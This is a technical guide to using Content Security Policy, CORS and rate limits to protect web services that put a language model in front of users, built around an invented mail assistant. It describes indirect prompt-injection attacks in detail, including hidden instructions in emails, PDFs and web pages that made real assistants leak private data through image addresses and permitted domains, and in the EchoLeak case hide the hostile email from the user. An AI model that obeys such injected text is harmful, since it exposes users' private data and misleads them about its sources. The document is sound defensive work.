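# Content Security Policy, CORS and rate limiting as defences for AI-powered web services

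## How a language model service works on the web, and where each control acts

Content Security Policy (CSP), cross-origin resource sharing (CORS) and rate limiting are three controls that protect websites and their servers. A CSP is a list of rules that a server sends with a page, and the browser uses it to limit what the page may load, run and connect to. CORS is a set of response headers, short lines of metadata sent before the content, that a server uses to let pages from other websites read its responses. A rate limit caps how much one caller may use in a given time. All three are older than the chatbots that now depend on them. Companies that put a language model on the web use them against problems the controls' designers did not have in mind, such as a model mistaking the text of an email for an instruction.

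*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 105 studies, divides the ways language models reach web users into agents built into the browser, cloud APIs (application programming interfaces, the addresses to which other programs send requests) and enterprise applications such as customer service chatbots. Services often combine these.

The running example is an invented mail assistant. Its users open a page at https://app.assistant.example. The page sends their questions to an API at https://api.assistant.example. Behind the API, a language model reads the user's mail and fetches web pages. The assistant's page displays the model's answers as formatted text, with headings, links and images.

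### Origins and the same-origin policy

A browser treats those two addresses as separate parties. It tells sites apart by origin, the combination of scheme (http or https), host (app.assistant.example) and port (the numbered channel on the server, 443 by default for https). *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011), the specification for origins, explains why the scheme and the full host name both count. If the scheme did not count, an attacker who tampered with an unencrypted page could use it to reach into the encrypted version of the same site. If only the end of the host name counted, a student's home page on a university server would share an origin with the university's grading system. The path after the host name does not count, so all pages with the same scheme, host and port share an origin.

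The browser enforces the same-origin policy, which stops a page from reading responses from another origin unless that origin permits it. The mail assistant recognises a logged-in user by a cookie, a small record that the browser attaches to requests to the assistant. Unless the cookie's settings forbid it, the browser also attaches it to requests triggered by other websites. PortSwigger's *Same-origin policy (SOP)* explains that without the policy, a hostile website could read a visitor's mail, because its requests would carry the visitor's login.

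The policy forbids a page from reading data from other origins but mostly allows it to send data to them. A page may send requests to any origin, and may display images, run scripts and apply style sheets from any origin. Barth points out that a browser that blocked all requests between origins would stop people from following hyperlinks. That is a fair defence of the design, but a good deal of private data has since leaked through the requests it allows.

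A script on the mail assistant's app page cannot read the API's responses until the API permits it, even though one company runs both. Developers sometimes miss this because they confuse an origin with a site. The web.dev article *"Same-site" and "same-origin" are frequently cited but often misunderstood* explains that two addresses belong to the same site if they share a scheme and a registered domain, even if their subdomains and ports differ. So app.assistant.example and api.assistant.example are one site but two origins. The browser will send a same-site cookie with the app page's requests to the API, but the page still needs the API's permission to read the responses. Requests from a forgotten blog at blog.assistant.example would carry the same cookie, which is a reason to keep the blog secure.

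### One question, from the browser to the model and back

Suppose a user asks the assistant what their landlord wrote this week. The server set the first control earlier, when it sent the page with a CSP in the headers. The browser alone enforces that policy, for as long as the page stays open.

When the user presses Enter, a script on the page prepares a request to the API. The browser checks the API's address against the CSP. According to W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), the current draft of the standard, the browser runs this check on each request "before it hits the network", and again on every redirect. It then applies CORS. Because the question is in JSON, a structured text format that an ordinary web form cannot produce, the browser first sends a preflight, a short request to check whether the API accepts such requests from the app's origin. If the API's reply does not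 permit the request, the browser does not send the question.

The server then identifies the caller, usually from a cookie or an access token, and compares the caller's recent use with a limit. If the caller has exceeded the limit, the server can refuse the request with status 429, "Too Many Requests", a code that *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) added to HTTP. Otherwise, it combines the operator's instructions, the user's question and perhaps some earlier conversation into a prompt, which is a single run of text, and passes it to the model.

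The model's output determines whether the service uses a tool. The model cannot access the mailbox directly, so it writes a request in an agreed format, for example to search the mail for the landlord's name. Ordinary code on the server runs the search and adds the results to the prompt. The model may then request another tool. If it requests a web page, the server retrieves the page through a server-side fetch, a web request made by a server, which browser rules cannot block. The model supplies the address, and only the server's code can refuse it. That code can also limit the number of tool calls. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024), a collection of attacks on real products, describes an attempt to trap ChatGPT in an endless chain of tool calls, which failed because OpenAI had capped the chain at ten.

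The model then writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a unit of text about the size of a short word. Most services stream the answer, which means the server forwards each piece as the model produces it so that the user can start reading straight away. The browser makes its CORS decision when the response headers arrive, before the first word of the answer. The script on the page then renders the answer's Markdown, turning it into HTML that the browser can display. Markdown is a plain notation in which asterisks mark bold type and brackets mark links and images.

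When an answer is streamed, the page can create an image as soon as the notation for it is complete, and the browser can request that image while the model is still generating the rest of the answer. A server filter that inspects only finished answers would therefore run after the request had gone out. To prevent the request, either the filter has to hold text back until it has checked it, or the page has to block images in the stream from rendering.

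### How text turns into an attack

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. Rehberger locates the cause in the assembled prompt, which combines trusted instructions and untrusted data that the model cannot reliably tell apart. The security company Preamble reported the flaw to OpenAI in May 2022. Developers know how to prevent SQL injection, a similar, older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command, but Rehberger writes that no such guidance exists for prompt injection.

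Prompt injection is direct when the user types the hostile text, and indirect when the text arrives in something the model reads on the user's behalf, such as a document, an email or a web page. Singh and colleagues consider indirect injection more dangerous because it can come from any outside source the system processes. With a mail assistant, for example, anyone who knows a user's email address can put text in front of the model, even if the user never opens the message.

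A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give an answer its developers trained it to refuse. People often use the term interchangeably with "prompt injection", but the two are different. A user who gets the mail assistant to disclose its operator's hidden instructions has carried out a direct prompt injection, while a user who gets it to write malware has jailbroken it. A single prompt can do both. For choosing defences, it matters more whether the user is the attacker, as in a jailbreak or direct injection, or the victim, as in an indirect injection.

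An attacker who uses indirect injection usually wants exfiltration, the sending of private data to a place the attacker can read. Microsoft (2025) describes this in two steps. First, the injected text gets the model to find or summarise some of the user's data, which the model can do because it is meant to read that data. The attacker then needs a way to get the result out, and Microsoft lists images as one way.

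An image address can carry data as well as a location. Websites routinely add search terms or reference numbers to the end of a web address, and the server that receives the request sees the whole address. The hostile email therefore directs the model to include an image in its answer, with an address on the attacker's server and the private data appended to it. The model does so, the page renders the image like any other, and the browser requests it from the attacker's server. That request delivers the data without the user clicking anything, even if the server returns only a single transparent pixel or nothing at all.

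Of the three controls, only CSP can stop the image request, because the browser checks the image's address against the policy's img-src directive before it sends anything. The request doesn't violate the same-origin policy, which restricts reading, because here the page only sends. CORS doesn't apply either. MDN's *Cross-Origin Resource Sharing (CORS)* lists the kinds of request that CORS covers, and it includes images only where a script draws them onto a canvas or takes a shape from them, not where a page simply displays them.

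Rehberger calls this flaw one of the most common vulnerabilities in applications built on language models and names eleven products in which he found and reported it, including ChatGPT, Claude, Google Bard, Bing Chat and GitHub Copilot Chat. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes a case very close to the running example. In January 2025 the research group Aim Labs showed that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data through an automatically fetched image, without the user clicking anything. The attack got past the CSP by using a Microsoft Teams address. A year later the programmer Simon Willison reported that Superhuman's mail assistant, when a user asked it to summarise recent mail, had sent the contents of dozens of other emails to an attacker's online form, on a domain that the CSP also permitted. In May 2026 Willison described another case, in which a Microsoft agent could send messages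 containing external images that leaked data when the user opened the messages.

CSP is therefore the right control for this leak, though a poorly written policy may not stop it. W3C describes CSP as "not intended as a first line of defense" against injected content and recommends it as a further layer behind careful handling of input and output. Data can also leak by routes other than images. Rehberger documents leaks through links that the user clicks, through the previews that chat programs such as Slack fetch for any link in a message, and through tools. The mail assistant's web-fetching tool is enough to leak data, since a model that can request any address can put private data into one. CSP does not apply to that request because it comes from the server.

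### Who enforces each control

The server sets the rules for both CSP and CORS, and the browser enforces them. For CORS, WHATWG's *Fetch* requires the browser to check the API's response for a header that either names the requesting page's origin or uses a wildcard to allow any origin. If it finds neither, the browser gives the script an error instead of the response, even though the response has already crossed the network.

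Without a browser, a few lines of Python or a standard command-line tool can send the same question to api.assistant.example and print the answer, ignoring the headers in the reply. No preflight takes place unless the programmer writes one. The program can also put any origin in the Origin header, which is trustworthy only when a browser fills it in. An API that relies on CORS to keep strangers out therefore stops only those who use a browser, so it needs its own login check.

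This is less of a defect than it sounds, because CSP and CORS exist to protect people using a browser that enforces them from untrusted websites and content. A script running outside a browser has no visitor's cookies to abuse and no page on which to plant an image. It can still cost the operator money, since every answer takes computing time, but the rate limit applies to it because the server counts the requests and the caller cannot opt out.

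A rate limit's weak point is deciding whom to count. Nottingham and Fielding deliberately left this to the server, which may identify a user by login or cookie and may count requests for one resource, across the whole server or across a group of servers. A server that counts by account will treat an attacker with a hundred accounts as a hundred customers. Counting methods such as the token bucket, in which callers use up credits that refill at a steady rate, do not solve this problem.

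The table shows which of the three controls can act at all against each of four attackers on the mail assistant, assuming the controls are configured well.

| Attacker | CSP (browser enforces) | CORS (browser enforces) | Rate limits (server enforces) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hostile website the user visits | Only against framing: it can stop the website from embedding the assistant's page | Yes: it stops the website's scripts from reading the API's responses | Partly: they cap the requests the website can trigger, but at the expense of the user's own allowance |
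| Hostile text the model reads | Partly: it can block images and connections on the page, but not server-side fetches | No | Partly: they can cap repeated tool calls, but one leak needs only one request |
| A hostile user | No: the user controls the browser | No: the user controls the browser | Yes, for volume; a single successful jailbreak fits within any limit |
| A script without a browser | No | No | Yes, if the server can tell callers apart |

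CORS controls whether a hostile website can read a response from another origin, but browsers send some simple requests without a preflight, just as they would a form submission. MDN explains that forms could always send such requests to any origin, so servers already needed protection against them. If the assistant's API accepts questions in that simple form, a hostile page can make a visitor's browser send them to the model repeatedly. The operator pays for every answer, even though the page cannot read the answers.

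The row on hostile text is the most worrying because the controls it lists can only limit what happens after the model has followed the hostile instructions. For example, the injected email could make the assistant tell the user that the landlord has a new bank account. That answer contains no image or link, so the browser has nothing to check against a policy, and the server counts only one ordinary question.

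## Writing a Content Security Policy for pages that show model output

The mail assistant's policy has to stop scripts that reach the page through the model's answers, as well as requests that carry data out without a script, such as the image request described above. A policy can block the scripts but none of these requests. Syncfusion's *Chat UI*, the documentation for a commercial chat component, offers a "strict" policy that lets only the site's own scripts run, but it also permits images from any https address and connections to any https or WebSocket server. It would not have blocked any of the image leaks described so far.

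### Starting from nothing

A policy consists of directives separated by semicolons. Each directive has a name and usually a list of permitted sources. The default-src directive supplies the list for any kind of resource without its own directive. W3C suggests starting with default-src 'none', which permits nothing, then adding only what the page needs. If a developer forgets the directive for fonts, the fonts fail to load and somebody notices, whereas a looser default would let the page load fonts from sources it doesn't need without any visible error.

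A specific directive replaces the default list rather than adding to it. If default-src permits the page's own origin and img-src permits only https://pictures.example, the browser refuses images from the page's own origin. Some directives fall back to others before default-src. If a policy omits worker-src, which controls web workers (scripts that run in the background), the browser checks child-src, then script-src, then default-src. A policy with neither worker-src nor child-src that permits scripts from the site's own origin therefore permits workers from there too, even if default-src is 'none'.

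A policy without default-src can leak data through hints in the page that make the browser fetch an address in advance or open a connection to a server early. No specific directive covers these requests, so the browser always allows them unless the policy sets default-src. If it does, the browser allows them only to servers that appear in at least one of the policy's lists. W3C concludes that a policy prevents exfiltration only as well as its least restrictive list does. For example, a policy of default-src 'none' with img-src * still lets data go to any server.

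### Scripts in the model's answer

Cross-site scripting (XSS) is an attack in which text from an attacker runs as a script in someone else's page. The browser runs the script with that page's origin. On the mail assistant's page, the script could request the user's mail from the API and read the responses, because CORS permits the app's origin to do so.

An attacker can use a model's output to get a script into a page. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) examines eight classic web flaws and argues that the model usually passes the attacker's text to a component that trusts the model's output, rather than creating the flaw itself. Its example for XSS is a flaw that Rehberger demonstrated in DeepSeek's chat page in 2024. The prompt contained an encoded string and an instruction to print only the decoded text. That text was an HTML frame whose address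 contained a script, and the page inserted it as HTML, so the script could read the user's access token and cookies. If a service saves such an answer in a chat history or a shared report, the script can run again for anyone who opens it later.

The study measured only one of the eight flaws it describes, server-side fetches to internal addresses, so it gives no success rate for XSS. Its measurements suggest that telling the model never to write HTML would be a weak defence. The researchers gave seven models a prompt that listed the permitted addresses and told them to refuse all others, then hid a contrary instruction in a stored customer review. Six models never fetched the forbidden address, but Llama 3.3 fetched it in all ten trials. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian therefore want the application's own code to encode or clean the output before the page displays it.

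CSP adds a second barrier with a nonce, a random value that the server puts both in the policy and on each script tag that it writes itself:

```
script-src 'nonce-{random}'
```

A script tag in the model's answer lacks the nonce, so the browser refuses to run it. W3C requires the server to generate a new nonce each time it sends the policy, and recommends at least 128 bits from a cryptographically secure generator. For scripts, a nonce works only on script tags, so the directive also blocks script in HTML attributes, such as a handler that runs when an image fails to load, and script in addresses that begin with javascript:, which the DeepSeek attack used.

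Many published policies add the keyword 'strict-dynamic', which lets a script with a valid nonce load further scripts from anywhere. W3C includes it in its recommended "Strict CSP" because it makes policies easier to deploy, but advises developers to avoid it where they can. If an attacker can influence which address a trusted script loads from, the keyword allows the attacker's script to run. The mail assistant does not need the keyword because its code ships as one file. Its script-src also omits 'self', the app's own origin, because including it could let an injected script tag without a nonce load any file on the app's server that the browser accepts as a script, possibly including user uploads.

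### The nonce that never changed

ChatGPT once sent a policy with the same nonce for everyone. Imperva's *XSS Marks the Spot* describes how a researcher uploaded an HTML file and asked ChatGPT about it. The answer cited the file, and clicking the citation opened the file's contents as a page under ChatGPT's own origin. A page opened this way inherits the policy of the page that opened it, so the policy blocked the file's script at first. The researcher then noticed that the nonce stayed the same, even with a different account and IP address. A new file that included the nonce ran its script.

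At this stage, the attack required the victim to upload the hostile file. The researcher got round this by altering a shared conversation so that its citations pointed to a file that any ChatGPT user could download. The victim then only had to open the conversation and click a citation. OpenAI fixed this by no longer turning cited files into pages under its own origin.

A cache between the server and the browser can produce the same fault in a correctly written service. If it stores the page together with its headers, every visitor receives the same nonce until the cache refreshes. Pages that show private mail should not be in a shared cache anyway. For a page that is the same for everyone, the policy can replace the nonce with a hash of each permitted script, which is a fingerprint of the script's exact contents.

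### Cleaning the answer as it streams

The ChatGPT case shows how a nonce can fail, so a page should also remove dangerous HTML from the model's answer before displaying it. Streaming complicates this because a dangerous tag can arrive in two pieces, each harmless on its own. Chrome for Developers' *Best practices to render streamed LLM responses* (2025) therefore advises developers to run a sanitiser, a program that strips script out of HTML, over everything received so far whenever a new piece arrives. If the sanitiser removes anything, the page should stop displaying the answer.

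The sample code in that article runs the sanitiser on the Markdown source. At that stage a Markdown link or image is still plain text, so the sanitiser has no HTML to check. Nalpas (2026), in newer guidance for Chrome, gives a better order, in which a parser first converts the Markdown into HTML off-screen and the sanitiser then cleans the result before it reaches the visible page.

Neither step is enough for images. Nalpas's example sanitiser settings allow images from any address, which is reasonable if the only aim is to stop scripts. TanStack's Markdown renderer for streamed answers disables raw HTML by default, but TanStack tells developers to apply their own rules to remote images and outbound links. Even a sanitiser that removes images can act too late, because browsers start loading an image as soon as a script sets the image element's address, even if the element is not on the visible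 page. A parser that builds ordinary elements off-screen can therefore send the request before the sanitiser runs. It is safest to drop outside images in the parser, before any element exists, with img-src as a backup in case the parser misses one.

### What Trusted Types add

Cleaning protects the page only if all of its code uses the sanitiser. According to W3C's *Trusted Types* (2024), the browser's programming interface has over 60 places where a string from an attacker can turn into running code. The best known is innerHTML, a property that turns any string it receives into part of the page. Human reviewers and automated tools often miss uses of these places, and a developer can add one in a single line.

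Trusted Types turn that mistake into an error. As MDN's *Trusted Types API* explains, the developer registers a named function that cleans HTML and returns it in a wrapper. The directive require-trusted-types-for 'script' then makes the browser reject unwrapped strings in places where they could run as code. A second directive, trusted-types, lists the names that code on the page may register, so that a library cannot add its own function that lets everything through. The browser does not check whether the function cleans anything, so the protection depends on the sanitiser that the developer puts inside it.

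The mail assistant registers one function, model-output, which passes each answer through a sanitiser called DOMPurify. DOMPurify also registers its own function, dompurify, so the policy lists both names. All major browsers have supported Trusted Types since February 2026. With one added line, the same code also cleans answers in older browsers, but those browsers don't enforce its use.

Firefox 148 also supports setHTML, a replacement for innerHTML that sanitises its input without a library. Mozilla's *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML* (2026) notes that a strict policy can permit setHTML while blocking the unsafe methods. If all of a service's users have browsers that support setHTML, the service could drop DOMPurify and permit no registered functions.

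### Images

These measures do not achieve the policy's second purpose, because an ordinary image on an attacker's server contains no script to remove. The main directive for that purpose is img-src.

Microsoft appears to have closed a leak of this kind in 2023. *Bing Chat*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes how a comment or advertisement on a web page could make Bing Chat put a summary of the page and the conversation into an image address. Rehberger reported the flaw on 8 April 2023, and Microsoft told him of a fix on 15 June. The attack no longer worked, and Bing Chat's page now had a CSP that permitted images from four Bing hosts. Rehberger didn't know everything Microsoft had changed, but he inferred that the policy was at least part of the fix.

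*Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering in RAG Chatbot Frontend* (veganmosfet, December 2025) found that the chat page of Dify, a popular open-source platform for building chatbots, applied no CSP to images by default. The tester added a PDF containing a hidden instruction to a chatbot's document collection. When a user asked about the PDF's subject, the chatbot retrieved the hidden text and leaked the user's name through an image URL. PromptArmor's *HuggingFace Chat Exfiltrates Data* describes the same flaw in HuggingChat, where a hostile web page extracted quarterly financial figures from a document the user had uploaded. PromptArmor reported the flaw to Hugging Face on 1 December 2025 and published its findings after receiving no answer.

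The developer of a chat page has three main options:

| Option | What the product loses | What can still leak through images |
|---|---|---|
| No images: img-src 'none' | All image files, including the interface's own icons unless the developer draws them in the page's HTML | Nothing |
| Own origin only: img-src 'self' | Pictures from newsletters, search results and other websites | Nothing, provided that no address on that origin forwards or publishes what it receives |
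| Own origin, plus a proxy that fetches outside pictures after checking their addresses | Some legitimate pictures, some speed, and the developers' time to build and maintain the checks | Whatever the checks let through |

The proxy needs the most care because it makes its outside requests from the server, where CSP cannot block them. If it fetches whatever address the model wrote, the private data leaves from the server instead of the browser.

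The *Security model* for OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run themselves, describes a control page that permits images from its own origin, images embedded in the page as data, and two fixed services for profile pictures. To show a website's icon next to a link, OpenClaw's server requests one fixed file from that website, /favicon.ico, and discards the rest of the link's address. The server rejects private and internal addresses, repeats the checks on every redirect, and limits the time and size of each request. According to the documentation, the operators of linked websites can still see the server's network address and tell that someone has linked to them. An attacker who owns a domain can use these requests to steal a short password by having it included in a linked subdomain's name, because a domain's owner can receive requests for any name beneath it. OpenClaw has a setting that turns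 the icons off.

Other products have checked image addresses against a list or a hidden rule. GitHub fixed the leak in Copilot Chat in 2024 by disabling images from untrusted domains, according to Willison's *GitHub Copilot Chat*. OpenAI's first fix for ChatGPT sent each image address to an OpenAI server, which checked whether the image was safe to display. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* found that ChatGPT still displayed some images from arbitrary domains. It also pointed out that outsiders could not inspect the rule, whereas anyone can read a CSP in the page's headers.

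A stricter proxy could fetch only addresses that appeared, character for character, in the user's mail before the model wrote its answer. This would stop the model from adding data to an address. An attacker could still send an email containing many addresses and have the model choose among them, and each choice would reveal a little information.

PromptArmor suggests asking the user before each outside image loads and showing the full address. This interrupts people constantly and requires them to recognise their own data inside a long address. It is also hard to combine with CSP, because a page cannot loosen its policy after loading. Showing an approved image would require either a policy that permits all images from the start or a proxy.

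The mail assistant permits images only from its own origin. Its users lose the pictures in newsletters, but a summary seldom needs them, and users can still open the original message. The same rule would be a much bigger drawback in a shopping assistant. EchoLeak, which went through a permitted Microsoft Teams address, showed that permitting one more domain for convenience is riskier than it looks.

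### Connections, styles and frames

The page's scripts need to reach the API, and connect-src permits that:

```
connect-src https://api.assistant.example
```

The keyword 'self' would not work here because the API has a different origin from the page. The connect-src directive covers the usual ways for a script to contact a server, including WebSockets and the event streams that many services use to deliver answers. It also covers the HTML ping attribute, which lets a link notify another server when the user clicks it. If an injected script got past the nonce, connect-src would stop it from sending the mailbox to another server by any of these methods.

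The assistant uses style-src 'self' to block style rules that arrive inside an answer. An attacker can write a rule that requests a background image only if a value on the page begins with a given letter, and a series of such rules can reveal the whole value. W3C describes using this method to steal a nonce, an attack that browsers counter by hiding nonces from style rules. The policy also blocks colours written directly into the HTML, so on a page that displays code, the highlighter has to use classes from the app's style sheet.

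The assistant embeds no other pages, so it sets frame-src 'none'. The default would have the same effect, but setting it explicitly makes the intention clear to the next developer. A product that runs small apps written by the model needs a sandboxed frame (an embedded page with restricted abilities) and a separate policy for that frame.

### Directives that default-src does not cover

The base-uri, form-action and frame-ancestors directives do not fall back to default-src. If a policy omits any of them, the browser applies no restriction for that directive, even when default-src is 'none'.

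The first, base-uri, protects the nonce. HTML's base tag changes the starting point for every relative address on the page. Suppose the page loads its own script from /app.js with a valid nonce. If an injected base tag pointing to an attacker's server comes before that script, the browser loads app.js from that server and runs it, because a valid nonce overrides any rule about where scripts come from. Setting base-uri 'none' makes the browser ignore the tag.

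The form-action directive limits where forms may send what the user types. Without it, an injected answer could display a convincing login form that sends the password to the attacker without any script. The assistant page sends the user's questions by script, so it can use form-action 'none'. The login page needs a form, so it gets its own policy.

The last of the three, frame-ancestors, lists the sites that may embed the page. Imperva reported a second flaw in ChatGPT that was much easier to exploit because ChatGPT let any site embed its pages. ChatGPT's page copied the address of a citation into a link without checking it, so the link could contain a script. Because the link opened in a new tab, the script ran only if the user held down a key while clicking. The researcher embedded a shared conversation in an invisible frame on another website, with a message asking visitors to hold the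 key and click. OpenAI fixed the flaw within hours by accepting only web, email and telephone addresses in citations. With frame-ancestors 'none', the browser would have refused to display the conversation inside the other website.

### What the policy does not govern

CSP controls what a page loads, but has little control over where the browser goes next. The W3C specification applies it to navigation in two cases, form submissions and addresses that begin with javascript:. If the model writes a link with private data in its address and the user clicks it, the browser goes there even under the strictest policy. The page can make this less likely by showing the full destination before it opens a link, or by removing any address that the model composed itself.

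A page can redirect the user without a click. HTML's meta refresh tag does this after a set time, and an injected script could do it immediately. Sanitisers normally remove the tag, which is another reason to sanitise the model's answer even where a nonce already blocks scripts.

WebRTC, the browser feature behind video calls, can send data directly to another machine, and `connect-src` and `default-src` do not restrict it. The current draft of CSP has a separate directive for it, `webrtc`. The assistant makes no video calls, so its policy includes `webrtc 'block'`, but browsers that do not support the directive ignore it.

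The policy also does not restrict browser extensions. W3C says that a site's policy should not interfere with them, because the user's wishes come before the site's. An AI assistant installed as an extension can therefore read the mail page and send requests that the page itself could not.

### The complete header

The server sends this as a single line. The line breaks here are for reading, and {random} stands for the new nonce.

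```
Content-Security-Policy:
  default-src 'none';
  script-src 'nonce-{random}';
  style-src 'self';
  img-src 'self';
  connect-src https://api.assistant.example;
  frame-src 'none';
  base-uri 'none';
  form-action 'none';
  frame-ancestors 'none';
  webrtc 'block';
  require-trusted-types-for 'script';
  trusted-types model-output dompurify
```

A developer can also put a policy in a meta tag, as Syncfusion's example does, but the header is better. Browsers ignore frame-ancestors in a meta tag, and they do not apply the policy to anything before the tag.

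Two rules cause confusion when somebody edits the policy later. If a directive appears twice in one policy, the browser uses only the first, so adding another img-src at the end changes nothing. If the server sends two whole policies, a request has to satisfy both. A second policy, perhaps from a hosting company's default settings, can therefore break the page but cannot weaken the first policy.

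Every HTML page on the app's origin needs a policy, including error pages and old help pages, since a script that runs on any of them could read the same mail. Before enforcing the policy, the team can send it in report-only mode, in which browsers report violations without blocking them.

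## Choosing which domains the policy allows

The mail assistant permits images only from its own origin, but many products need images from other domains. A search assistant needs thumbnails, and a sales tool needs its customers' logos. Their developers list the domains that host these images, and they tend to assume a domain is safe if a company like Google or Microsoft owns it. But the browser checks only that the image's address matches the list, and can't control what the server does with the request. Because an image address can carry private data to any listed domain, the developer has to work out whether an attacker could retrieve the data from there.

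GitHub had this problem years before it had a chatbot. GitHub (2017) describes an audit in which the security company Cure53 assumed that an attacker could already add HTML to a GitHub page, and looked for ways to get data out. GitHub had by then cut its img-src directive from a wildcard to nine entries, but two of the outside services on the list could still be used to leak data. Google Analytics recorded the text in one part of an image address, so an attacker with an account there could use it to collect text from GitHub's pages. Gravatar, which supplies profile pictures, had a feature that GitHub's engineers had not known about. It let a page name a substitute picture for people who had none, and Gravatar's proxy would fetch that picture from any server.

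AI products have since leaked data through permitted domains because anyone could publish on the domain, the domain stored what browsers sent to it, its registration had lapsed, or its server fetched other addresses on request.

### Domains where anyone can publish

In 2023 Google gave its chatbot Bard access to users' personal documents. Willison describes an attack soon afterwards in which text inside a shared Google Doc made Bard put data from the conversation into an image address. Google's policy restricted images to *.google.com, but that pattern covers script.google.com, where anyone can use Google's Apps Script service to run a small program that logs the requests it receives. Google said it had fixed the flaw.

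A month later the researcher Kai Greshake and PromptArmor found the same weakness in Writer.com, a writing assistant for companies. They hid an instruction in white text on a white web page. When a user asked Writer to summarise the page, the model copied 50 characters from the middle of the user's uploaded files into an image address on CloudFront, Amazon's content delivery network. Writer's policy permitted *.cloudfront.net, and any Amazon customer can get a host name under that domain. The researchers reported the flaw on 29 November 2023. A week later Writer replied that it saw no security issue, because real customer accounts could not reach any website. By 18 December the leak appeared to be closed.

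Both policies used a wildcard. Under W3C's matching rules, *.google.com covers every subdomain at any depth, including any that Google creates after a developer writes the policy. Writer's wildcard was worse because CloudFront gives subdomains to any customer.

Lists outside a CSP can contain the same mistake. Google's programming tool Antigravity had a list of domains its browser could visit, and Willison noticed that the default list included webhook.site, a service that logs requests for whoever sets up a page there.

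### Domains that store what they receive

Superhuman's mail assistant leaked dozens of emails to an online form, as described earlier. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* explains why the policy let them through. Superhuman had permitted docs.google.com, which hosts both Google Docs and Google Forms. The creator of a form can write a link with the answers already filled in, and one version of that link submits the form as soon as a browser requests it. Browsers make the same kind of request when they load an image, so using the link as an image's address also submits the form. Superhuman's user's browser got no picture back, but Google had already saved the emails as an answer to the attacker's form.

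PromptArmor extracted the full text of several emails in a single answer, and parts of more than 40 in a further test. The user did not have to open the hostile message. Superhuman learned of the flaw on a Friday night in December 2025, switched off the affected features that Monday and released a first fix the next day. The following April, PromptArmor found that the same kind of form address worked against OpenAI's Codex, which had recently gained an email plugin. PromptArmor's *Codex for Everything Exfiltrates Connected Data* reports that OpenAI has fixed the flaw.

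In these cases, no request went to the attacker's own server, so an operator who searched the network logs for unfamiliar domains would have found only Google domains.

### Domains whose registration has lapsed

In 2025 the security company Noma found a flaw called ForcedLeak in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents that work with customer records. Noma put instructions into a web form that companies use to collect sales enquiries. When an employee asked the agent about the enquiry, the agent followed the instructions, looked up the email addresses of the company's sales leads and added them to an image URL.

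The image was on my-salesforce-cms.com. Salesforce's policy still allowed that domain and all its subdomains, although the registration had expired. According to BeyondMachines' *Critical flaw in Salesforce Agentforce enables data exfiltration through AI agent exploitation*, the researchers bought the domain for five dollars. Noma, which Salesforce Ben quotes, called the purchase essential because the policy would otherwise have blocked the leak.

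The policy became unsafe without anyone editing it. A code review would have found nothing wrong when a developer added the domain, and later reviews would probably have missed the problem because they look at lines that change. Salesforce took back the domain and corrected the rest of its list of allowed domains.

### EchoLeak, one safeguard at a time

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a company's mail, files and chats. When Aim Labs attacked it in January 2025, the CSP was among the last of its several layers of protection. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the researchers' own account.

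Microsoft used a classifier to stop prompt injections in incoming text from reaching the model. Aim Labs wrote the instructions in its email as if they were for the recipient and never mentioned an AI, and the classifier did not block it.

The email then had to reach the model. Copilot retrieves only material that seems relevant to the user's question, so a single odd message would rarely be retrieved. Aim Labs sent one very long email divided into sections on ordinary subjects, such as staff induction and leave of absence, and repeated the instructions in each section. A question on any of these subjects could bring the email into the same prompt as confidential files. Copilot did not separate outside email from internal documents, which Ravia considers the central fault.

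The instructions told the model to find the most sensitive information it could and put it in a web address. Microsoft's filter removed links and images that pointed outside the company, but it did not recognise a second Markdown notation, in which the text contains a short label and the address appears further down. Images written this way also got through, and the browser loads images without a click.

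At that point the CSP stopped the attack. Copilot's img-src directive, which Ravia prints in full, had 29 different entries, 14 of them listed twice. The duplicates suggest that somebody had merged two lists without reading them. The attacker's server was not among the 29, so Aim Labs searched the permitted domains for a service that would pass a request on. SharePoint had one, but it worked only if the user had accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. Microsoft Teams had another, for previewing links, which needed no action from the user. The browser requested an image from a Teams URL that contained the attacker's address and the stolen data, and Teams passed the request on to the attacker.

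The one remaining safeguard was that Copilot normally names the sources of an answer, so the user might have noticed a strange email among them. But the email included an instruction to its "recipient" never to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out. Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and knew of no real attack.

### A redirect is not a server-side fetch

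Accounts disagree about what Teams did with the request. Willison called the Teams address an open redirect, which sends the browser to any address a link specifies. SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) also describes attackers redirecting the content to their own server. The case study *EchoLeak* describes a server-side fetch, in which Microsoft's server contacted the attacker's. The difference matters when choosing domains because a CSP can stop a redirect but not a server-side fetch.

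The browser checks redirects as well as first requests. If a policy permits images only from pictures.example, and that server redirects the browser to attacker.example, the browser blocks the redirect because attacker.example is not on the list. The original address has already gone to pictures.example, but nothing goes to the attacker. In a server-side fetch, pictures.example contacts attacker.example itself. The browser makes only one request, to a permitted domain, so it has no second address to check.

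An open redirect therefore could not have carried the data from Copilot's page to an unlisted server. EchoLeak used a server-side fetch instead. Ravia writes that the SharePoint service made its request "on behalf of the client" and that the Teams address had the same outcome. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* quotes a Microsoft employee who described the Teams address as a proxy that retrieves and caches outside images. The case study says the attacker's log might have shown the victim's own network address, but its researchers did not reproduce the attack, and the browser would have had to contact a server that the policy forbade.

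A browser expecting an image will follow redirects if every destination is on the policy's list, which creates a weakness in policies that try to permit only part of a domain. Ravia overstates the rule in one place by writing that the browser will not follow redirects.

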